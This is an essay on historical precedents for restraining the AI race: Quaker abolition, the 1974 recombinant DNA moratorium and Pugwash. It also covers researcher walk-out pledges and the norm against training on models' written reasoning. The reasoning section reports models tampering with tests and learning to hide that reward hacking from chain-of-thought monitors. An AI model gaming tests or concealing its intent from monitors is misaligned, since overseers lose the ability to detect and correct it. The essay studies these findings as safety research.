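After disciplining their own members, Quakers began to press everyone else. In 1783 British Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade. Nine of the twelve men who formed a London committee to campaign for abolition in 1787 were Quakers. Quakers supplied money, printers and a nationwide network of correspondents, but their refusal to swear oaths kept them out of Parliament, so they needed Anglican allies. Granville Sharp had fought for enslaved people in the courts, Thomas Clarkson travelled the ports collecting evidence, and William Wilberforce put the case in the House of Commons. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom from a Quaker merchant, was one of eight Black abolitionists who thanked the Quakers in 1785, and he later wrote a bestselling account of his life.

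Woolman had stopped eating sugar because slaves grew it. In 1791, after the Commons rejected abolition, a mass boycott of sugar began, which Clarkson estimated 300,000 people joined. The boycott gave people without a vote, especially women, a way to take part in the campaign. But Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, too long afterward to credit the boycott with the law. It abolished slavery in most of the colonies only in 1833, after repeated uprisings in the Caribbean.

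### Working at a frontier AI company

Like the early Quakers, the AI safety community was involved from the start in what many of its members now oppose. Its members helped DeepMind and OpenAI get funding, and founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Members who want to work at these companies can therefore point to many respected predecessors.

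People who defend taking jobs at AI companies mainly argue that the companies will fill those jobs anyway. If an engineer who builds more capable models is 5% more productive than the person who would be hired in her place, her joining speeds the company up by only 5% of one engineer's work. If she also persuades her team to run a safety test it would have skipped, she may well do more good than harm. Safety researchers have another reason to join, because the companies' newest models are often unavailable anywhere else.

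If 500 people reason this way and join, together they would add only as much as 25 engineers if the company could have replaced each of them with someone almost as good. But it could not find 500 such people at once, so they add more than that. They also make the company more respectable. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, suggests that the public may see the people who know the technology best still building it and infer that the dangers are mild. And someone who joins to push for caution acquires colleagues, a salary and usually shares, all of which make it harder to conclude later that she should leave.

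Much of the disagreement is about how much influence insiders have. Safety staff have won computing power for their research, but outsiders rarely learn what else the staff asked for and did not get. Some who resigned had come to think they had too little say.

Employees can hold alarming views about AI and stay at the companies building it. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the July 2026 petition on pacing and compared the coming surge in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project. The petition did not ask its signers to stop doing anything. Their position resembles Woolman's in 1742, when he wrote the bill of sale and then said what he thought of it. Woolman's objection mattered because he later stopped writing such papers and then persuaded others to stop.

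### A conditional walk-out

The LessWrong proposal is meant to get round the weakness of acting alone. A researcher would pledge to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier AI company sign. She could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish a running count for each unnamed company and keep the signers' names secret until every count reached N. The proposer took the idea partly from biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

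Economists call this kind of promise an assurance contract. It removes the worst outcome for a cautious researcher, which is to give up her work while everyone else carries on. But managers could still dismiss people who walked out, and a foreigner on a common type of US work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The organisers would also have to check, without employers finding out, that each signer worked at a frontier company, and the proposer knew of no risk-free way to do so. Even the first step, a survey on which version of the pledge people might accept, would probably need approval from a research ethics board.

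Choosing N is also difficult. If it were 100, fewer than 1% of the people who list OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn would have to stop, which might have little effect on the company unless those 100 were unusually hard to replace. If it were 1,000, OpenAI would need nearly three times as many signers as the July petition had there. Because every company must reach N, the least willing workforce can prevent action at all of them. On 28 July, about 1,095 of the petition's 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and only about 40 worked elsewhere. Signing the petition was also a far smaller sacrifice than walking out would be.

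Dropping the reluctant companies from the list would make the pledge easier to trigger but less useful. One commenter on the proposal estimated that companies such as xAI were two to five months behind the leaders, so they would overtake them during a year-long stoppage. The commenter also doubted that a walk-out would slow progress much if computing power and data mattered more than researchers. The proposer replied that companies still needed their researchers, but accepted that it might soon be too late for a walk-out to have a major effect.

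If the pledge were triggered, publishing the names would be the only way to enforce it, since nobody would have the power to punish a signer who kept working. An agreement between companies would avoid putting employees at risk. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model and resume only once they have met safety thresholds. The paper's versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause. But in the voluntary versions managers decide whether to stop, and the walk-out was meant for people who cannot wait for their managers to act.

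### Boycotting chatbots

Customers can also refuse to take part. Early in 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, at first mainly over a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign grew sharply at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Defense Department after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. The analytics firm Sensor Tower measured a 295% rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app on 28 February from the day before, and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

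A one-day jump in uninstalls from a low starting point is better evidence of anger than of lost business. It does suggest that customers will punish a company for conduct they dislike when a rival has visibly behaved differently. But most people who switched presumably kept paying a frontier AI company or using its free product, so the boycott did little to slow AI development. In this it differed from the sugar boycott, where people who bought honey instead were not paying another slave plantation.

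### Whether anything like Quaker discipline exists

The AI safety community has nothing close to disownment. The nearest thing to a sanction has come from 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism. By July 2024 it had stopped advertising most OpenAI jobs that were not directly about safety or security. It kept listing the safety jobs, and no one announced a penalty for people who took the others. The Yearly Meeting took roughly the same position in 1716, when it cautioned members but did not censure them.

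The AI safety community can't expel anyone, because it has no list of members and no agreement on what would count as an offence. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes one possible rule, under which researchers would refuse to develop certain kinds of system until they were highly confident that those systems were safe. Other rules would forbid any work that makes models more capable, or any job at a frontier company. A safety researcher at Anthropic would break the rule against frontier jobs, might break the rule against capabilities work, and would comply with the first. Funders, conference organisers and the people who run shared offices could impose penalties if they agreed on a rule, but many of them have friends, partners or investments at the companies. In this respect the community looks more like the Yearly Meeting of 1700, when most of the leaders owned slaves,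 than that of 1776.

Even a community that had a clear rule and was not itself complicit would find it harder to argue against working at AI companies than the Quakers found it to argue against slaveholding. A Quaker who freed his slaves helped them whatever his neighbours did, but an engineer who turns down a job makes nobody safer unless the company builds its models more slowly or more carefully as a result. Colleagues who share all her fears can sincerely believe that her refusal would have the opposite effect.

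## Agreeing to hold back a technique: recombinant DNA and the readable reasoning of AI models

A profession can ask its members to give up a single technique without leaving their jobs. In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, and nobody is known to have run either kind before scientists agreed on safety rules seven months later. AI developers have a similar rule against training a model on its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. A model trained that way may learn to write reasoning that looks good but no longer shows what the model is doing.

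### What the biologists feared

Bacteria carry some of their genes on plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside the cell. By 1973 biologists could cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, insert DNA from another organism, close the ring and put it back into a bacterium. When the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own, so one cell can yield billions of copies overnight. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, began with genes for antibiotic resistance and soon used frog DNA as well.

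The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, another Stanford biochemist, had planned to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and called Berg to object. He was concerned that if the altered bacteria settled in a laboratory worker's gut, they might carry cancer-causing genes from person to person. Nobody knew how likely this was. Berg asked other scientists, who could not rule it out, and he postponed the experiment.

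Cohen and Boyer's method made such experiments much easier. Biologists who heard about it at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the request in *Science* that September, and the Academy turned to Berg.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg's committee had eleven members, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

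- making plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to produce toxins that those strains did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature;
- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to any other DNA that copies itself.

In the letter, the committee asked scientists only to think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. Apart from the deferred experiments, all other work could continue. The committee admitted that it was judging potential risks that hardly any experiments had measured. It wanted the deferral to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

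Several of the signers were giving up experiments that few other people could do. Cohen also controlled a plasmid that other laboratories wanted, and he sent it only to scientists who promised not to use it for the most worrying experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council told its laboratories to observe the deferral.

### Asilomar and the first rules

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, some from as far away as the Soviet Union. A few lawyers also came, along with more than a dozen journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Environmental groups and unions representing laboratory staff had no delegates. Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter asking for a wider group to make the decisions.

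The biologists disagreed about almost every estimate of risk. Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter and wanted to lift the moratorium. On the third evening the lawyers explained that a university could face heavy damages if an experiment made somebody ill, which seems to have made common rules more appealing to the doubters. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning all but a handful of participants voted for it.

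The statement sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk and matched each to a level of containment. Some containment was physical, such as safety cabinets, airlocks and filtered air. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, championed a second kind, the use of crippled bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Two independent barriers would then have to fail before an accident became dangerous. The statement also said that scientists should not yet attempt some experiments, including those using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

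The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary room where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed unit of the kind built for lethal viruses. In the weakened strains known as EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A biologist who wanted to copy random fragments of frog DNA needed a P2 laboratory and an EK2 strain. For monkey or human DNA, which was more likely to contain viruses that infect people, she needed either a P4 laboratory and an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory and a strain that had also passed tests in animals.

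### Cambridge intervenes, and the rules loosen

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council asked for a three-month halt to all work that needed P3 or P4 containment. It later extended the halt.

The council then appointed a board of residents, among them a nurse, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer, to study the question. The board spent months hearing from scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council wrote the recommendations into law in February. The law also covered private companies, which the federal guidelines did not.

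Congress considered several bills to regulate the research nationally but passed none. By then the evidence was becoming more reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* proved very poor at colonising the gut, and experiments published in 1979 found that DNA from a mouse tumour virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA work. This doesn't show that the halt was unnecessary, since in 1974 nobody had done the experiments that later justified relaxing the rules.

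### Why the moratorium held

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, and most of their leaders knew one another. NIH had not yet made any rules, but a biologist who ignored the letter would soon be applying to the agency for another grant. She would also want to publish, and the journals that mattered most to her had printed the letter. Keeping the experiment secret would have protected her, but it would not have helped her career.

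The request was also easy to meet. It covered two kinds of experiment and came with a promise of a meeting within months, so most biologists lost little by waiting. Little money was at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, but Genentech, which Boyer co-founded to exploit the method, was not established until 1976.

All the known violations came later and were of the NIH guidelines, not the moratorium. Early in 1977 a team at San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. *Science* revealed the episode that September, and a Senate committee held hearings. In 1980 a biologist at San Diego copied a virus that the guidelines barred him from using. The same year Martin Cline of the University of California, Los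 Angeles, treated patients in Italy and Israel with recombinant DNA without his university's permission, and NIH withdrew some of his funding.

Other scientists obeyed the guidelines when it was difficult to do so. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, who wanted to copy the human insulin gene, took his team to a British military laboratory in 1978 because it had the P4 containment they needed. They spent weeks there, but because of contamination they came home with the rat gene instead. Genentech succeeded first, using a gene it had built from chemicals, which the rules on human DNA did not cover. Gilbert's trip is evidence that a norm, or at least an enforceable rule, survived competition. Genentech's success shows that a specific rule can also steer competitors towards methods it does not cover.

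### The complaint that scientists decided for everyone

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the biologists had made public policy in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Historians, including Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board, and Susan Wright, have argued that the organisers reduced the question of who should control a powerful technology to one about laboratory safety, on which they were the experts. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

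Berg replied in *Nature* in 2008 that the participants had only a few days and had to settle the immediate danger, while many of the other uses were still remote. He also thought that letting journalists watch the scientists argue had helped win the public's trust. A broader agenda might well have prevented any agreement. But the public probably could have taken part, since the residents of Cambridge learned the subject in a few months and reached nearly the same conclusion as NIH.

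Berg drew another lesson that bears directly on AI. He wrote that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public early, because it will be too late once companies dominate the research.

### Two imitations in AI

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in January 2017 chose the place deliberately. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the meeting, adopted 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. The signers, who included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, agreed among other things that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems designed to improve themselves should be under strict safety and control measures. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

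But the principles did not require anyone to stop doing anything. Berg's letter described experiments precisely enough for a graduate student to tell whether hers was on the list, whereas two companies in a race could both sincerely claim not to be cutting corners. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that the principle against racing achieved little. In it, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that he hopes slowdowns will become common.

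In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), but published only a much smaller version. It said it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

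Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. The delay also applied only to OpenAI. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size, and they estimated that reproducing it would cost about $50,000 in computing. The delay did give researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, and it made caution about publishing a topic of discussion in the field. OpenAI never published its next model, GPT-3, and in 2020 began to sell access to it instead. Keeping a model on its own servers lets a company cut off abusers, but it also protects a valuable product, so it is hard to tell from the later practice whether the caution of 2019 became a norm.

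### Why readable reasoning is useful

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. It might note that a program fails a test, suggest a cause, try a fix and find that the fix doesn't work. Developers can have another model read this text and flag any sign that the first is cheating or planning something its users would not want.

Two features of today's models make this possible, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a 2025 talk by Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI. The models' design forces them to write out intermediate steps when a task is hard enough, and they are bad at leaving information out of their reasoning even when told to. Neither feature is guaranteed to last. Korbak warned that the text could drift from legible English, that training could distort it directly or indirectly, and that models with new designs could reason in numbers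 instead of words.

Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can train it to hide misbehavior. Suppose a model earns 1 point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Its honest programs pass 60% of the time, but it always passes if it tampers with the tests. Its developers notice that it often announces the tampering in its reasoning, and they subtract 1 point each time it does. Announced tampering now earns 0 and honest work averages 0.6, but unannounced tampering still earns 1. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so the penalty teaches the model to tamper without announcing it. If the developers had left the reasoning out of the score, both kinds of tampering would have earned 1, and the model would have had no incentive to hide anything.

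OpenAI researchers found this pattern in real models in early 2025, in results quoted by the essay *The Most Forbidden Technique*. They detected reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) far more accurately when they read the models' reasoning than when they watched only the models' actions. When they trained against suspicious reasoning, the models learned to hide their intent and went on cheating. The AI safety community drew from this a norm against such training, which the essay's title sums up.

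### From one company's rule to a joint paper

OpenAI had already made this its own rule. Pachocki writes that the company saw the value of monitoring when it first developed reasoning models. When it released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the reasoning because users who read it might complain and put pressure on the company to train the model to write something more presentable. He acknowledges that OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on the text, but says that monitoring mattered more. OpenAI has since "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process".

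In July 2025, researchers from rival companies co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity. Korbak was then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research. The paper's 41 authors included Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Google DeepMind employed 11 of them, OpenAI 6, Anthropic 5, and Meta and Amazon one each. None worked at xAI or any Chinese company.

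Like Berg's committee, the group included people who could change what their own laboratories did, but it asked for less. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the paper asked developers to build standard tests of how well others can monitor a model's reasoning, to publish the results, and to weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It did not list experiments to defer or set a date for deciding on stricter rules. A company could decide that a more capable model was worth the loss of readability and still have done what the paper asked.

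The authors also had no funder like NIH behind them. A frontier AI company raises its money from investors and customers, who may never ask how it trained a model, and it can make large profits from a model without publishing in a journal. In Europe, however, part of the reporting has become a formal commitment. TNW notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report covers the company's evaluations and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

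### Who adopted the norm

OpenAI's rule came before the paper, so the paper cannot have caused it. The paper more plausibly influenced OpenAI's tests. The company published a set of them in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025, five months after its employees had helped to ask for such tests, but OpenAI might have built them anyway.

Anthropic changed more. When it trained Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, it had not clearly decided whether to keep scores away from the reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. By Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, it was reporting exposure of the reasoning to scores as an error, so it had accepted that this should not happen. The joint paper may have persuaded Anthropic, but so may OpenAI's experiments.

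Google has stated the rule too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anca Dragan also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

| Company | Authors of the 2025 paper | What it has said or done about training on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | Has tried to avoid it since its first reasoning model |
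| Anthropic | 5 | Had no clear position for Claude Opus 4; later reported exposure as an error |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | Says it does not penalise written reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 0 | Scored the reasoning of its R1 model for harmlessness |

DeepSeek described its method in January 2025, before the joint paper. The company scored R1's whole response, including its reasoning, for harmful content, and rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language. Both probably looked like sensible ways to make a product safer and easier to read. The norm is hard to spread partly because a developer who has not heard the argument for leaving harmful content in a model's reasoning alone will naturally want to correct it.

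### Accidental breaches

A technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the scoring system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, separate error had affected fewer than 0.01% of the episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. These figures come from Anthropic's own reports, which Redwood Research collected and criticised.

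Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random examples of what the scoring system received would probably have revealed the larger error. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99% of the time. Redwood estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process to prevent most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. The failure was therefore probably organisational. Many teams build training tasks in parallel, and Redwood guesses that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for such errors.

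The damage is harder to estimate. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Claude models put less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't consider these accidents the main cause. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, which training does score, and habits learned there may carry over to its written reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning to argue that its models were safe, which may explain why it took less care. Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the scores.

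Outsiders know about the errors only because Anthropic reported them. In 1977 a rival down the corridor could see which plasmid a colleague was using, but outsiders cannot inspect a company's training runs. Companies will learn to say less if admitting mistakes brings them only criticism and staying silent brings none. Redwood was careful to thank Anthropic for its openness.

### What Google found in a small training run

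Google's accident produced some of the clearest evidence for the norm. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any model Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes it at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

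During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating much less. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones increased from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring system, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the increase in silent hacks, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

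Cheng also points out that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when instructed to. This is a warning sign because the more easily a model can shape its reasoning, the weaker that reasoning is as evidence. The test that revealed this ability did not exist when Google released the model.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

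In March 2026 OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning.

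A company could follow the rule against training on reasoning and still run into the last of these problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that as models get better at predicting text, the basic skill developers train into them, they also reason better without written steps. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The study used imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but concluded that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

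The issue became public with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported large improvements in science, coding and cybersecurity. Two days before the release, The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI was using a technique that made models reveal less of their thinking. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) treated this as approaching a safety redline. Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. TNW noted that, as of 5 September, OpenAI had not confirmed that it had deliberately given up readability for capability.

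Whether or not that report is true, OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The 2025 paper had recommended that companies weigh readability against capability, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much weight it gave readability. As far as anyone has shown, the narrower rule about scoring did hold, and following it requires a much smaller sacrifice than delaying the company's best model.

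Some researchers hope to reverse the loss of readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training explicitly for informative reasoning improved monitoring, both in models whose reasoning had deteriorated and in those whose reasoning had not. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training. If the method works, companies will need a subtler norm than "never train on the reasoning", one that allows training that makes the text more informative but forbids training that only makes it look better. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether companies had followed this norm. Pachocki also hopes to combine reading the text with monitors that examine the numbers inside the network.

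### The attempt at limits across companies

Balesni later joined OpenAI and worked on an agreement between companies to prevent the loss of readable reasoning. The fullest account of it is in the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who was also an author of the 2025 paper, wrote the letter after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. They say that Balesni discussed the work with board members and senior executives and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. They don't say which other companies took part or how far the work had got.

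The three deny leaking the information behind The Information's article, and say the article undermined their work on limits. This is plausible, because companies can't inspect one another's models during training. Each has to guess whether its rivals are holding back, so a report that the leader has stopped doing so gives the others a reason to stop too. Pachocki wrote at the time that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting".

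The letter asks OpenAI and its rivals not to pursue developments that make models harder to monitor for as long as they depend on monitoring for safety. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, likewise argue that AI must not be made more capable by sacrificing the ability to scrutinise it. This is a much bigger request than Berg's, which was that biologists put off a few experiments for some months. A company that accepted this limit might have to abandon its most promising design for as long as the problem lasted.

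A limit on designs would also need a definition that engineers could apply. Companies could measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and agree not to exceed some level. But ordinary progress raises that level too, so a strict limit would soon restrict how capable models could become. A ban on particular designs would not restrict ordinary progress, but companies would have to reveal enough of their most closely guarded work to competitors to prove they were complying.

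## Private talks between rival camps: Pugwash and the AI scientists' dialogues

Rivals who cannot inspect one another's work can still let their scientists talk in private, as the Pugwash conferences did during the Cold War. Admirers credit those conferences with a part in several nuclear treaties. Chinese and Western AI scientists have held meetings on the same model since 2023. There is good evidence that Pugwash changed some Soviet scientists' views, but weaker evidence that those scientists changed what their leaders did. The AI meetings have produced five joint statements, but nobody has shown that a company or a government acted on them.

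### How Pugwash worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered the whole human race, and asked scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. A businessman, Cyrus Eaton, paid for the meeting. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) collects studies by historians who have since worked through the archives.

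A small committee decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation. Participants came as individuals and spoke mostly off the record, according to Rethinking Security (2025), a British network of peace organisations. A Soviet physicist could therefore explore a compromise without committing Moscow to it, and an American could listen without appearing to negotiate. Afterwards they were supposed to quietly pass on what they had learned to officials they knew at home. The organisers deliberately invited some Westerners with government ties. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, became President Kennedy's science adviser soon afterwards.

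### Black boxes and the test ban

By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a nuclear test ban for four years, and the main obstacle was underground explosions. Seismometers detect these, but a small explosion looks much like an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which Soviet leaders regarded as an excuse for spying. More seismometers on Soviet soil would have reduced the number of suspicious tremors. But the network that government experts had proposed in 1958 relied on 160 to 170 staffed posts around the world, so it too would have brought foreigners into the country.

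At the London Pugwash conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists, including the Soviet physicist Igor Tamm, suggested a way round this. The host country would install sealed automatic instruments, nicknamed black boxes, and periodically hand them to an international body that would check the seals and read the records. In December, Soviet negotiators proposed such stations at the official talks in Geneva. On 19 December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three stations and two or three inspections a year.

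The idea had gone from a conference to the head of a government in three months. But Kennedy's negotiators wanted at least seven inspections, and neither side gave way. The treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so nobody needed the black boxes, and the proposal at most helped to keep the talks going.

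Other pressures probably mattered more. The Cuban missile crisis came between the London conference and Khrushchev's letter, and it left both leaders eager for agreements. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, carried messages between them. Public anger about radioactive fallout had also been growing for years. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in his commentary for Kraft and Sachse, argues that this outcry, not scientific consensus, made governments deal with the problem. British Pugwash, in *Learning to think in new ways*, claims only that the conferences "contributed to the elaboration" of the treaty, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

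### The argument against missile defence

The second claim concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to think these defences were dangerous, although many people thought a weapon that only shoots down other weapons was harmless.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can shoot down 200. If its rival fires everything, 800 still get through. But if the country with the defence attacks first and destroys 850 missiles on the ground, the rival can retaliate with only 150, and the defence might stop them all. In a crisis, the defended country would be tempted to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, to strike even earlier. The rival could also build more missiles. To get 150 past the defence after losing 850 on the ground, it would need 1,200.

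Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, argued in 1992 that a community of American strategists and scientists, mostly at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, had worked out by about 1960 how enemies could cooperate to make nuclear war less likely. Some of them joined or advised Kennedy's government. Their ideas then reached Soviet scientists, partly through Pugwash, which Adler described as a kind of "switchboard" for making and keeping connections.

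Evangelista traced the argument about missile defence into the Soviet Union in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Rani re-examined Evangelista's evidence step by step in a 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical. He met American scientists informally over the following months, and by the end of the year he had become more sympathetic, according to two Americans who spoke to him before and after. Rani considers this strong evidence that the talks changed minds. Soviet scientists could have read the same argument in American journals, but there American scientists wrote about American interests.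 In person they could explain why limits on missile defence would also suit the Soviet Union, and keep explaining until their listeners believed they meant it.

The argument then had to reach the people who made the decision. Soviet scientists in Pugwash had connections, sometimes through the president of the Academy of Sciences, to the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and to Leonid Brezhnev, who took over from Khrushchev in October 1964. Almost no record survives of what the scientists told them, but the leaders were at least paying attention. They noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a conference in 1967, and that December Soviet officials attended a smaller Soviet–American meeting that had grown out of Pugwash.

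Kosygin, the prime minister, was still not persuaded in June 1967, about three years after Millionshchikov had begun to change his mind. When Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, urged Kosygin that month to accept limits, he replied angrily that defence was moral and attack immoral. The scientists were therefore not his only possible source for the American case, since McNamara had made it to him directly.

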